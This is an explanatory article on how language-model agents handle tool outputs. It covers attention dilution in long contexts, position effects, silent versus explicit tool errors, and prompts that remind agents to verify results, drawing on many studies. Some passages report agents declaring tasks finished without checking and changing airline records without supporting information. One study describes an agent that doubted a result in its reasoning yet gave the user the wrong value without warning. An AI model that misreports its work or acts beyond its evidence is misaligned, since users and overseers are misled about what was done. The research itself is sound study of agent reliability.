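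The 26.3% figure also includes failures in which agents declared a task finished without checking or tools located a visible button incorrectly. Based on the averages that Shao and colleagues report, those two groups account for 74 of the 88 failures. In the other 14, about 4% of the total, the tool failed to expose something about the screen.

Outdated screens mostly fall into a separate category. For example, an agent called cua reported that a key press had succeeded before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. There were about 11 timing failures like this one.

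These shares describe defects in code and are weak evidence of how often agents fail in use. The researchers first confirmed 99 defects from users' reports, then looked for the same mistakes in the other applications and counted each one they could reproduce. Mistakes that are easy to recognise in code are therefore overrepresented in the total.

### Reconstructing the context

To decide whether the model could have read a warning, an investigator needs the exact context from which it chose the action. The best evidence is a copy of the request that the harness sent to the model for that step, including any images. If the warning isn't in the request, the investigator should also check summaries and the agent's own notes, which may have preserved its content in other words.

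Few logs include the full request sent to the model, so the investigator usually has to rebuild it. This requires the harness version and settings, which determine how much of an output the model received. It also requires a record of which calls the model requested in the same response and when each result came back. For agents that use a screen, the investigator needs the screenshot or page description that the tool returned. A video of the screen is not enough, because it may show a dialog that the tool never captured. Shao and colleagues logged both screen recordings and the tools' return values in their own test runs.

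If the old harness cut an output at a fixed number of characters, rerunning it on the full log will usually reproduce the cut. Rerunning won't reliably reproduce a summary that a language model wrote by sampling, because the model may include a warning in one attempt and omit it in the next. If nobody saved the original summary, the investigator can estimate how often such summaries mention the warning, but can't tell whether the original did.

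## What long histories and cluttered outputs do to recall

Even when a harness sends the model a warning in full, the warning may have little effect on the next action. In a long run, tens of thousands of tokens of files, logs and search results may surround it, and even a single verbose output can place it among hundreds of irrelevant fields. Most researchers have studied this by asking models questions about long contexts, and the problem is much worse in some models than in others.

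### How attention spreads over a longer context

In each layer, the model scores every earlier token by roughly how relevant it is to the current one. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which add up to 1 and set how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Each layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own scores. Because softmax gives every token some weight, each token added to the context slightly reduces the weight of the others.

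Suppose the model is about to choose a command, and one head scores the relevant token of a warning Δ higher than n other tokens, which all have the same score. The weight of the relevant token is

weight = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n)

With Δ = 8, e^Δ is about 2,981, so the same warning with the same score gets a weight of 0.75 among 1,000 other tokens and 0.03 among 100,000. To keep the weight at 0.75, the gap Δ would have to grow with the logarithm of n. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives this requirement for softmax attention generally.

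| Other tokens (n) | Weight if Δ = 8 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.75 | Weight if scores are sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 | 0.86 |

The last column multiplies all scores by ln n / ln 1,000, which widens the gap as the context grows. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) report that developers often use this kind of sharpening and show that the right amount depends on how many tokens score close to the highest one. Too little sharpening gives the top candidates nearly equal weights, while too much puts almost all the weight on very few tokens, which is harmful if a misleading line scores slightly higher than the warning. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring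 tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the relevant token's weight.

The illustration also leaves out that a model has many heads, and information that one head gives little weight may reach the output through another. In practice, the other tokens don't have equal scores, and the more of them there are, the more likely one is to score highly by coincidence. Scores also depend on a token's position in the context.

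Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a real model. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a query, with the whole collection in its context. On one dataset, the model named the right document for 95.8% of queries when the collection had about 45,000 tokens, but for only 0.2% at about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so the model had partly located the answer but failed to output it.

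Sharpening the scores and limiting how many documents some layers attend to raised the result at a million tokens to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search method built on the same base model. This supports dilution as the cause. However, Gollapudi and colleagues trained the model on collections of 256 documents and tested it on 10,000, so the collapse is weak evidence of how large models trained on long contexts behave.

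### Length, distance and density

When people say that an agent "lost" an output in a long run, they may mean that the context was too long, that the output was too far from the decision, or that the output contained too many irrelevant fields. In an ordinary run, context length and distance increase together, because every step adds text after the output.

An experiment can vary length, distance and density separately. Adding unrelated text before the warning makes the context longer but leaves the warning just as close to the decision. Moving the warning within a fixed context changes only its position. Surrounding it with irrelevant fields, while removing the same amount of text elsewhere, changes only the density. The formula above depends only on the number of tokens, so any effect of distance or density must come from something it omits. A likely reason for an effect of density is that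 an output's other fields resemble the relevant one more than unrelated text does, and so receive higher scores.

A language model normally processes every token in its context, whereas a person who skims doesn't look at some of the lines. Saying that an agent "skimmed" a verbose output could therefore mean that most of the fields had almost no effect on the action it chose. It could also mean that the model picked up something coarse, such as "status: ok", without comparing individual values, in which case it would answer general questions about the output correctly and precise ones wrongly.

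Agents can literally skim an output if the harness stores it and lets them request parts of it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compares agents that receive a simulator's report in their context with agents that receive a table of contents and choose which lines to read. In one example, the simulation writes the correct value in two places, and the agent's answer depends on which copy it reads. The researchers reran all 11,007 inputs the agents had written and searched every tool result. This let them check separately whether the simulation had produced the right value, whether the agent had received it, and whether the agent had answered with it.

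### Position in the context

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known study of position, Liu and colleagues put the answer to a question in one of many documents and varied where that document appeared. Models used the answer less reliably when it was in the middle than when it was at either end. An agent's context usually begins with instructions and the task, so most of its older tool outputs are in the middle. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text in the middle may still contain the answer, so it shouldn't be deleted just because it is hard to use.

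*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalysed part of the 2023 data to separate the effect of position from that of length. When the right document came first, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 hardly changed accuracy. Moving that document within a set of 20 changed it more. The reanalysis covers one model, and its position comparison uses only 40 questions, in contexts that are short by current standards.

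Researchers disagree about whether the weakness is permanent. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it mathematically from the models' architecture and reports that it deepened during the first 100 training steps of a small model. But *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts substantially reduced it in Hunyuan-A13B, a larger model. The architecture may favour the ends of the context, but training can evidently offset much of this bias.

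Tests of newer models only partly support that view. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long context and filled the rest with other text. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, and four newer ones.

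| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end / middle | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end / middle |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 / 8 | 98 / 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 / 68 | 100 / 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 / 98 | 100 / 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 / 96 | 100 / 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 / 96 | 98 / 78 |

Three of the four newer models showed no clear weakness when the problem was in the middle of 64,000 tokens of solved problems, but all four did much worse when it was in the middle of only 8,000 tokens of unsolved ones. The content of the surrounding text can therefore matter more than its length. In the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested first, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% at the end. Repeating the problem at the end of an 8,000-token context brought all nine models to within four points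 of their usual accuracy.

These results don't carry over directly to tool outputs, because the experiment moved the task itself rather than a fact needed for it. A model given a task among other unsolved problems may fail to identify which one to answer, a difficulty that an agent with a clear request wouldn't have. The study also includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and developers publish little that could fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven established families of long-context tests in the main result tables for the four newer models and found none.

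Coding agents sometimes reopen a file after its contents have moved far back in the context. In *CORVUS*, Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that 834 of 3,207 file reads (26%) by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 were repeats. They list buried content, changed files and agents checking their own edits as reasons, but don't measure how often each applies. Their harness puts the current contents of the relevant files at the end of the context before every step, which reduced repeated reads by up to 86% and left success rates about the same. Having the contents closer may explain part of the reduction, but the harness also removes outdated copies of the files.

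### Dense tool logs at equal length

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long records of a guessing game, to separate the effect of density from that of total length. In each round, a simulated player asks a tool which items fit certain clues, guesses a hidden item, and receives feedback on which attributes of the guess were right. A rule-based program generates the records, so the tested model chooses none of the tool calls and receives only a finished record and a question with a known answer. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can read the outputs, but not whether they would influence its actions.

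Fang and colleagues produced the records in two formats of comparable total length. In the concise format, the tool returns only the items that meet every condition, and it can take hundreds of rounds to fill the context. In the verbose format, the tool returns a full list for each condition and the model must find the items common to all the lists, so there are fewer rounds with much larger outputs.

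Some questions are about the tool's outputs, such as whether an item appears in the lists from two particular rounds. Others are about the feedback, such as how many attributes in a guess were correct. For each question, the researchers calculated how many tokens a model must go through to find and combine the evidence. The accuracies below are for GPT-4.1 with contexts of 128,000 tokens.

| Format | Question about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
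|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Total length can't explain these differences, because it was the same throughout. In the verbose format, GPT-4.1 answered 68.2% of the feedback questions but only 25.3% of those about tool outputs. Part of this gap is probably because naming the two items that follow a given item in a long list requires more precision than counting correct attributes in one round of feedback.

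Comparing the formats avoids most of that problem. Changing from concise to verbose outputs lowered accuracy on tool questions by 11 points and raised it on feedback questions by 21. Large tool outputs therefore did little harm when the answer was elsewhere, and having fewer rounds to track helped. The benchmark has 75 questions of each kind per format at this length, or 150 if the figures combine its two versions, so the 11-point drop could be due to chance, though the 21-point rise is less likely to be.

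The number of tokens to go through is also an imperfect measure of density. A long list would score equally high whether every entry mattered or only one did, although only the latter list is cluttered.

The two versions of the benchmark show how prior knowledge can be mistaken for reading. In one, the items are Pokémon, and GPT-4.1 identified the hidden one from the whole record in roughly 30 to 40% of cases at the shorter lengths. In the other, the researchers replaced all names and attributes with codes, and nearly every model's score on this task fell to almost zero. Someone who asks an agent a factual question about an output should likewise check that the model couldn't have known the answer without it.

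Scores also fell as total length grew, but by very different amounts across models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined mainly beyond 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 averaged below 30 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. These models all date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models handle such lengths.

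### Long searches that end early

Unlike a prepared record, an agent's own history includes failed attempts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models on three benchmarks of difficult search questions. The agents could take up to 100 turns and usually had room for at least 200,000 tokens. A language model classified each run by whether the agent gave up, answered with doubts, or answered confidently, and it agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs.

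Accuracy fell sharply as runs grew longer. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three benchmarks, 45 to 58% of runs ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer it had expressed doubts about, compared with 14 to 26% on the other two. None of the BrowseComp runs had run out of context or turns.

Hard questions lead to long runs, so we would expect long runs to fail more often even if length did no harm. Xia and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by how often each model solved them. Early endings were also common among the failures on questions that a model usually solved. They then labelled the steps in which the agent was making no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more of these steps were more likely to end inconclusively. Longer runs were also more likely to end inconclusively when the share of these steps was similar. Telling the agent to continue made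 almost no difference, lowering the rate for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%.

When the harness summarised the history at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-397B's inconclusive endings on BrowseComp fell from 53.4% to 2.4% and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. The accumulated text clearly affected the agent's decision to stop. But the agent also made 57.7 tool calls per question instead of 21.7, and 38.0% of its runs ended without any answer. The gain in accuracy may come from more searching rather than better recall of earlier results.

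The study doesn't test whether the agents could still report what particular pages contained. An agent may stop because it correctly remembers every failed search. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a similar result from a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues, in which web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. Chung and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to agents losing track of the goal and repeating themselves, and less to failures to retrieve information.

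### When fuller web pages help

Many developers of web agents have assumed that agents do better with shorter, less cluttered outputs. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Read More, Think More* on 330 office tasks, such as filtering lists and ordering items in a company's software. They gave agents each page either as an accessibility tree, a compact outline mainly of the elements a user can operate, or as HTML, the page's full code. In the runs they measured, the tree version took about 6,700 input tokens per step and the HTML version about 56,700.

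The longer HTML version helped several of the more capable models. GPT-5.1 completed 73.3% of tasks with HTML and 55.8% with the tree, compared with 67.0% and 52.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56.7% and 45.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 and Gemini gained about half as much from HTML when the researchers limited how long the models could reason.

Most of the open-weight models did worse with HTML. Success rates fell from 46.7% to 38.8% for gpt-oss-120b, from 46.4% to 27.6% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and from 18.2% to 3.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's older o3-mini also lost 7.6 points, so whether a model is proprietary or open does not fully explain the difference.

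The effect also depended on the task. HTML helped Claude complete about 39 more of the 60 filtering tasks, which accounts for most of its overall gain. With limited reasoning, GPT-5.1 completed about 23 more of these tasks with HTML but about 15 fewer of the 50 form-filling tasks. The fuller page can evidently help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others, perhaps depending on whether the compact outline already contains what the task requires.

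Enomoto and colleagues looked for an explanation in the actions the browser rejected. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b tried to use nonexistent elements much more often, while GPT-5.1 did so about as rarely as before. All the models they examined had fewer clicks blocked by another element, possibly because the HTML included layout information showing which elements overlapped. The experiment therefore changed the amount of useful information as well as the amount of text, so it can't measure the effect of clutter alone.

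Formatting mattered too. When the researchers converted the HTML from tags to indented text, Gemini's gain over the tree shrank from 11.2 to 2.7 points, and the remaining gain could be due to chance.

Earlier pages also helped. Keeping the previous nine in the context, as accessibility trees, raised the success rate of Gemini with little reasoning from 28.5% to 39.4%. GPT-5.1's rate rose by three points, which could be due to chance. Sending only the changes between pages used about a third of the tokens and worked about as well for several models, but Gemini with little reasoning kept less than half of its gain. The tasks ended after at most 15 steps, so the agents never accumulated a history like those in the long searches.

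## Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

In the long-context studies, models had to find relevant facts in mostly correct text. Tools also return wrong outputs, which can show whether an agent responds to an output's content or only to a sign that something failed. Suppose the agent freeing disk space asks a tool how many copies of the March billing records exist, and the true number is one. Both outputs below are made up for illustration.

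```
explicit error:   ERROR: count-copies timed out after 30 s
silent error:     copies of March billing records: 3
```

An explicit error is a message that the call failed. A silent error looks like a normal result but has wrong content. To catch a silent error, the agent has to compare the result with something else it has seen, such as an earlier warning that a folder held the only copy of its files.

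An agent that relies on the second line and deletes the folder has used the output without detecting the error. This is the opposite of ignoring a warning, because the output had too much influence.

### A broken calculator

Research on silent errors in tool outputs goes back to *Tools Fail* (2024), in which Sun, Min and colleagues gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with results from a broken calculator. For example, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than their best results without a calculator.

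The models were better at judging whether the calculator's results were correct than at solving problems when those results were wrong. GPT-3.5 solved only 23% of the problems when the prompt included the broken calculator's result. When Sun and colleagues asked it only to accept or reject results, half of which were correct, it judged 79% of them correctly. Someone who tests an agent by asking whether an output looks right may therefore overestimate how well it will handle the same output during a task.

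Whether the models rejected a wrong number depended much more on how different it looked from the right one as a string of characters than on how far it was from the right value. These models are now old, and each had only one output to consider, which was not part of a longer task.

### Faults in the middle of a task

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, by Obada Kraishan, tests agents during longer tasks. Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates file systems, travel booking, share trading and similar environments. In each faulty run, a program between the agent and its tools made one call go wrong and let later calls work normally. Three of the faults produced an explicit error: the call timed out, the tool was no longer available, or the tool rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the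 program altered the result, for instance changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

Six models completed 1,920 runs, including runs without a fault. The models were one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The analysis excludes 226 runs in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

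Kraishan scored four things separately. An agent *noticed* the fault if, in what it wrote next, it treated the result as a problem. It *replanned* if its next action differed from the failed one in the tool or the arguments. It *recovered* if the environment ended in the same state as in a run of the same model without a fault. It *repeated itself* if it called the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault.

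| What happened to the call | Noticed | Recovered | Repeated itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8% | 63.3% | not scored |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors. The rates for the three kinds were within one percentage point of each other, even though the kinds call for different responses. Agents noticed 58.8% of the silent errors, but this figure is imprecise because there were only 24 tasks (95% confidence interval 46 to 71%).

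In the first row, agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded, so they would probably have reported some of the silent errors even if the result had been correct. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate when the value is wrong, we can estimate how many of the remaining errors they caught.

```
silent errors:    (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%
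explicit errors:  (91.3 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 88%
```

By this estimate, agents missed more than half of the silent errors. The correction is rough, partly because Kraishan measured false alarms at the midpoint of the fault-free runs, but the wrong values usually appeared near the beginning.

A language model labelled whether the agent had noticed a problem. It was given one tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but was not told whether the run contained a fault. Kraishan also labelled 92 of the runs by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed in 85.9% of cases. Two raters who each choose "noticed" most of the time will often agree by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for.

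```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
  = (0.859 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.69
```

The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.545. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. With a kappa of 0.69, the labels are good enough to compare conditions that differ by 32 points, but labelling errors could easily produce a difference of a few points. Random mistakes by the judge would make the gap look smaller than it is if they were equally common in every condition. It would be more worrying if the judge detected reactions more easily when the tool's result contained an error message, because that would make the gap look larger.

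An earlier version of the labels also separated agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that explained it away. The judge and the human agreed much less on this distinction (κ = 0.47), so the study can't show how often agents notice a problem and then explain it away.

The recovery column can understate the harm from silent errors because it measures only whether agents reached the expected end state. After silent errors, agents reached that state about as often as two fault-free runs agreed with each other. However, the fault altered only the result that the agent received, and the environment stayed correct. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the user is misinformed even though the account is in the right state.

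Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of runs in which they noticed the problem and 55.7% of runs in which they did not. This comparison is misleading because agents noticed almost every missing tool but often could not do without it, and they missed many wrong values that did not harm the end state. Among runs with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed the problem were more likely to recover. When Kraishan also controlled for the model, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

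Most of the repetitions were new attempts with different arguments. Agents made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of faulty runs.

### Reasoning models

In matched runs, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same family, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same. The difference in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. Claude's difference disappeared under a different statistical analysis, and DeepSeek's could be due to chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

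*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when it measured what agents did with wrong values rather than what they wrote about them. The study altered the results of web searches, a code-running tool, and a second model that summarised documents, then counted how often the wrong content ended up in the agent's final answer. For both sizes of Qwen3 tested, the reasoning version adopted plausible wrong content less often with all three tools. With web search, the larger model adopted it 75.7% of the time without reasoning and 57.7% with reasoning, and the smaller model 81.9% without and 63.1% with.

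The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tasks differ. The difference in measurement may also matter. Kraishan counts an agent as not having noticed a problem if it spots the problem and deals with it without comment, and reasoning models may deal with problems this way more often. Their higher rate of replanning fits this explanation, but it would also fit if they just vary their actions more.

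### One decision with three different outputs

Agents in these studies took different routes to the faults, so their histories differed when they reached them. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by giving every agent the same recorded history up to a chosen point in an online-shopping workflow. The last value in that history was correct, wrong but plausible, or missing because of an explicit error. The agent then continued on its own. This is close to a replacement test, but it compares the outcome of the whole task instead of the next action.

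In one example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A tool that should summarise the user's interests as "local sports" returns "blockchain". The agent can recognise the mistake only by comparing the label with the viewing history.

The ranges below cover ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 167 such decisions.

| Last value in the history | Agent noticed a problem | Agent completed the task |
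|---|---|---|
| Correct | not applicable | 72–83% |
| Silent error | 21–34% | 28–40% |
| Explicit error | 47–59% | 51–56% |

Every model completed more tasks after an explicit error than after a wrong value, even though an explicit error gives the agent no value. The noticing rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues also required the agent to act on the problem. The gap between explicit and silent errors is similar, at 24 to 33 points depending on the model, so recent and much stronger models still have this weakness. *RITE* also made every error easy to fix, since calling the original tool again would return the correct value. Agents whose tool kept returning the same wrong value would probably do worse.

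Agents that noticed an error often still failed the task. When they noticed a silent error, they completed the task in 65.5% of runs in which they called the original tool again and 38.7% of runs in which they didn't. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found even less benefit from noticing among computer-use agents that had to continue from their own earlier mistakes. They completed 15.6% of tasks when they recognised the mistake and 12.2% when they didn't.

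A drop in success is weaker evidence than a measure of whether agents notice a fault, because the fault may remove information that the task needs. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), altered outputs reduced every tested model's success more than faults in the tools' interface or operation did. In the hardest group of tasks, where the researchers removed evidence from the outputs, at least one model solved 49 of 144. With the most severe removals, models solved only 2.1% of tasks, but some of the tasks may have been unsolvable.

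### How much the content matters

Kraishan concludes that agents react to error messages but not to the substance of a tool's output. The large gap between explicit and silent errors supports the claim about error messages, but other results show that agents also react to the content.

Yang and colleagues varied how plausible the wrong search results were. For a question about the German chancellor, one version of the results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, another gave an invented name, and a third gave the number 11, the answer to an unrelated question. Averaged over 14 models and 418 questions, agents adopted plausible wrong answers 68.0% of the time, invented or implausible ones 36.9% of the time, and unrelated ones 12.6% of the time. None of the results contained an error message, so agents that responded only to error messages would have adopted all three kinds equally often.

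*RITE* shows a similar pattern. Agents noticed 34.2% of wrong values that fell into a neighbouring numerical range, but only 9.9% of categories that were too broad or too narrow, possibly because an agent can check a number directly against another record but must consider the whole situation to notice a wrong category.

An agent searches because it may not know the answer, so adopting a wrong search result isn't always a mistake on its part. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that the models answered correctly without a tool. Plausible wrong results still led the models to abandon the right answer in 56.4% of these cases. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rate was 33 to 40%.

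An agent may be harder to mislead when its context contains other evidence. *ToolGate* (2026) examined cases in which a model answering questions about images already had the right answer before a tool returned a false result. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). It could still check the result against the image, whereas an agent relying on its memory of a fact has nothing in its context to check against.

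### Correct outputs that contradict what the model expects

The same trust in tools helps when the tool is right and the model's memory is wrong. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. Each question required a tool, which returned a different value from the one the model was likely to remember, such as a different share price. Soni counted a result as ignored if the model called the tool but did not use the returned data in its final answer.

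Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 17 ignored the tool's result on about 1 to 5% of questions. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B, at 11.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B, at 30.4%. These are percentages of all questions, including those for which the model never called the tool. Llama-3.1-8B skipped the call on 20.6% of questions, so it ignored about 38% of the results it received.

Models rarely ignore tool outputs in *ToolFailBench*, and they often adopt what the tools return in the study of unreliable tools. These findings are compatible because most models follow what a tool returns, whether or not they should. Training a model to rely less on tools may therefore also make it reject more correct results.

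The rates also depend on how strictly a program or judge decides whether a result was used. Soni combined the verdicts of two language models with a rule that looked for the returned value in the answer, and agreement on ignored results was only moderate (κ = 0.53). By the rule alone, the median rate of ignored results across the 17 models was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. The finance rate may be higher because models used remembered prices instead of the tool's result, but some may also have rephrased a correct figure in a way the rule missed.

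*ToolFailBench* measures only final answers to single questions. An agent that includes the right share price in its answer might still have bought the shares without considering the price, so these rates don't measure how often tool outputs fail to influence an action.

### Recoveries without comment

Agents often get past a wrong output without mentioning it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, started with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. The researchers replaced one output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools. They did this 3,175 times, using three models and six kinds of replacement.

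The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the judged runs, or nearly two-thirds of these recoveries, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that was fluently written. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78%.

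Such high recovery rates depend on good evidence later in the run. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), which also used HotpotQA, found that agents could do worse with persistently misleading evidence than with no evidence. They regained much of the lost performance when only the early evidence was misleading and later calls returned correct results.

A silent recovery can happen in several ways. The agent may have found the altered output odd and so searched again. It may have believed the output until a later result replaced it, or it may have known the answer from training and never relied on the output. The altered output changed the agent's behaviour in the first case and perhaps the second, but the final text would look the same in all three. We therefore can't conclude from an agent's silence that an output had no effect.

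Yang and colleagues found that agents often made more tool calls when the results were wrong, especially with the code-running tool, which suggests that they were checking the results. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes questioned a result and even wrote down the correct value, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning, so the user could not tell from the answer that the agent had doubted it.

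A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent noticed the mistake, since accurate evidence that comes later can lead it to the right answer even if it never questioned the earlier output. A replacement test could show whether the altered output changed the agent's next action.

### Reminders to check the results

Kraishan added a line to the system prompt of the two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this had no measurable effect. They noticed 59.6% of silent errors with the instruction and 60.6% without it, and false alarms did not change.

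Other reminders have worked better. In *Tools Fail*, warning GPT-3.5 that the tool could be wrong and asking it to verify the output raised its accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify results made models less likely to adopt wrong content from any of the three tools, and lowered accuracy only slightly when the tools were right.

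Kraishan suggests that a general instruction has less effect when an agent also has a plan to carry out. The wording may also matter, because telling the model that the tool makes mistakes gives it a reason to doubt the result, while asking it to compare the result with its expectations does not. The null result comes from testing one sentence on one family of models, so it is weak evidence against reminders in general.

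Noticing more errors doesn't necessarily lead agents to complete more tasks. Zhang and colleagues had three models treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and take an extra step to consider whether it needed verification. All three noticed more silent errors and called the original tool again more often, but the gains in completed tasks were modest, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no gain.

*When Tools Fail* (2026) tested agents on tasks that can be solved in more than one way, with both explicit and silent faults. When the prompt warned of failures, the average success rate rose from 39.0% to 49.2% for GPT-5.5, but only from 26.5% to 28.7% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 21.9% to 23.1% for a small Qwen model. The paper also found that the ability to cope with faults improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than performance on the basic tasks, so using a larger model isn't an easy solution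 either.

A developer can also turn some silent errors into explicit ones. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that learns rules for how results should relate to calls, either from normal runs or from the tools' public specifications. When a result breaks a rule, the program alerts the agent and lists tools it could use to recover. Agents with this program completed more of the tasks from *When Tools Fail*. The improvement came from the list of tools, and a more detailed diagnosis had no detectable further effect. The program can catch only errors that break one of its rules, so a count of three backup copies would pass unless a rule compared it with the earlier warning.

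### Error pages on the web

Agents notice most explicit errors but may draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) used a program that sat between web agents and websites and could replace a page with an error page. A person who saw a failed connection or server error would usually reload the page. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed on three benchmarks, with and without a prompt line advising them to refresh the page.

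| Benchmark | No error | Network error | Network error, with advice | Server error | Server error, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, a network error cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because agents quickly reported that the task was impossible. The error page clearly changed what they did, so it counts as used, but they treated a temporary fault as permanent.

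The WebVoyager agent behaved differently. Its harness sends it to Google when it encounters an error, which helped when only one site had failed. With network errors, its runs lengthened from 17.1 to 24.4 steps, and almost all of them failed. The advice to refresh the page rather than use Google restored nearly all of the lost success. On REAL, the same advice made runs with network errors about as long as normal ones, but they didn't succeed more often. An agent's response to an explicit error therefore depends heavily on its harness and instructions. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models may reload pages without advice.

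Kara and colleagues also delayed the scripts that make a page work, so that buttons or images were missing but no message explained why. On the 112 REAL tasks, agents reloaded pages 46 times with GPT-4o, 37 times with Qwen2.5-VL and 15 times with GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS can't process images and received no screenshots, so it may never have received evidence that the page was broken.

When an agent gives up after an explicit error, the user can at least see that it did. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* examines agents that continue without the information they needed. The researchers made essential lookups fail in simulated airline customer service, then checked whether any later output supported the agents' changes to records. Some agents completed the task but changed records without such support, and an ordinary score would count these runs as successes.

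## Why agents repeat a call that has just failed

Repeating a failed call can be sensible, for example after a timeout, but if the error states that a folder doesn't exist or that a date has the wrong format, the same call will fail again. Experiments with small models suggest that agents repeat such calls because the failed call stays in the context and language models tend to copy text that is already there. A model may therefore take in the error and still become more likely to repeat the call.

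### Corrective gain

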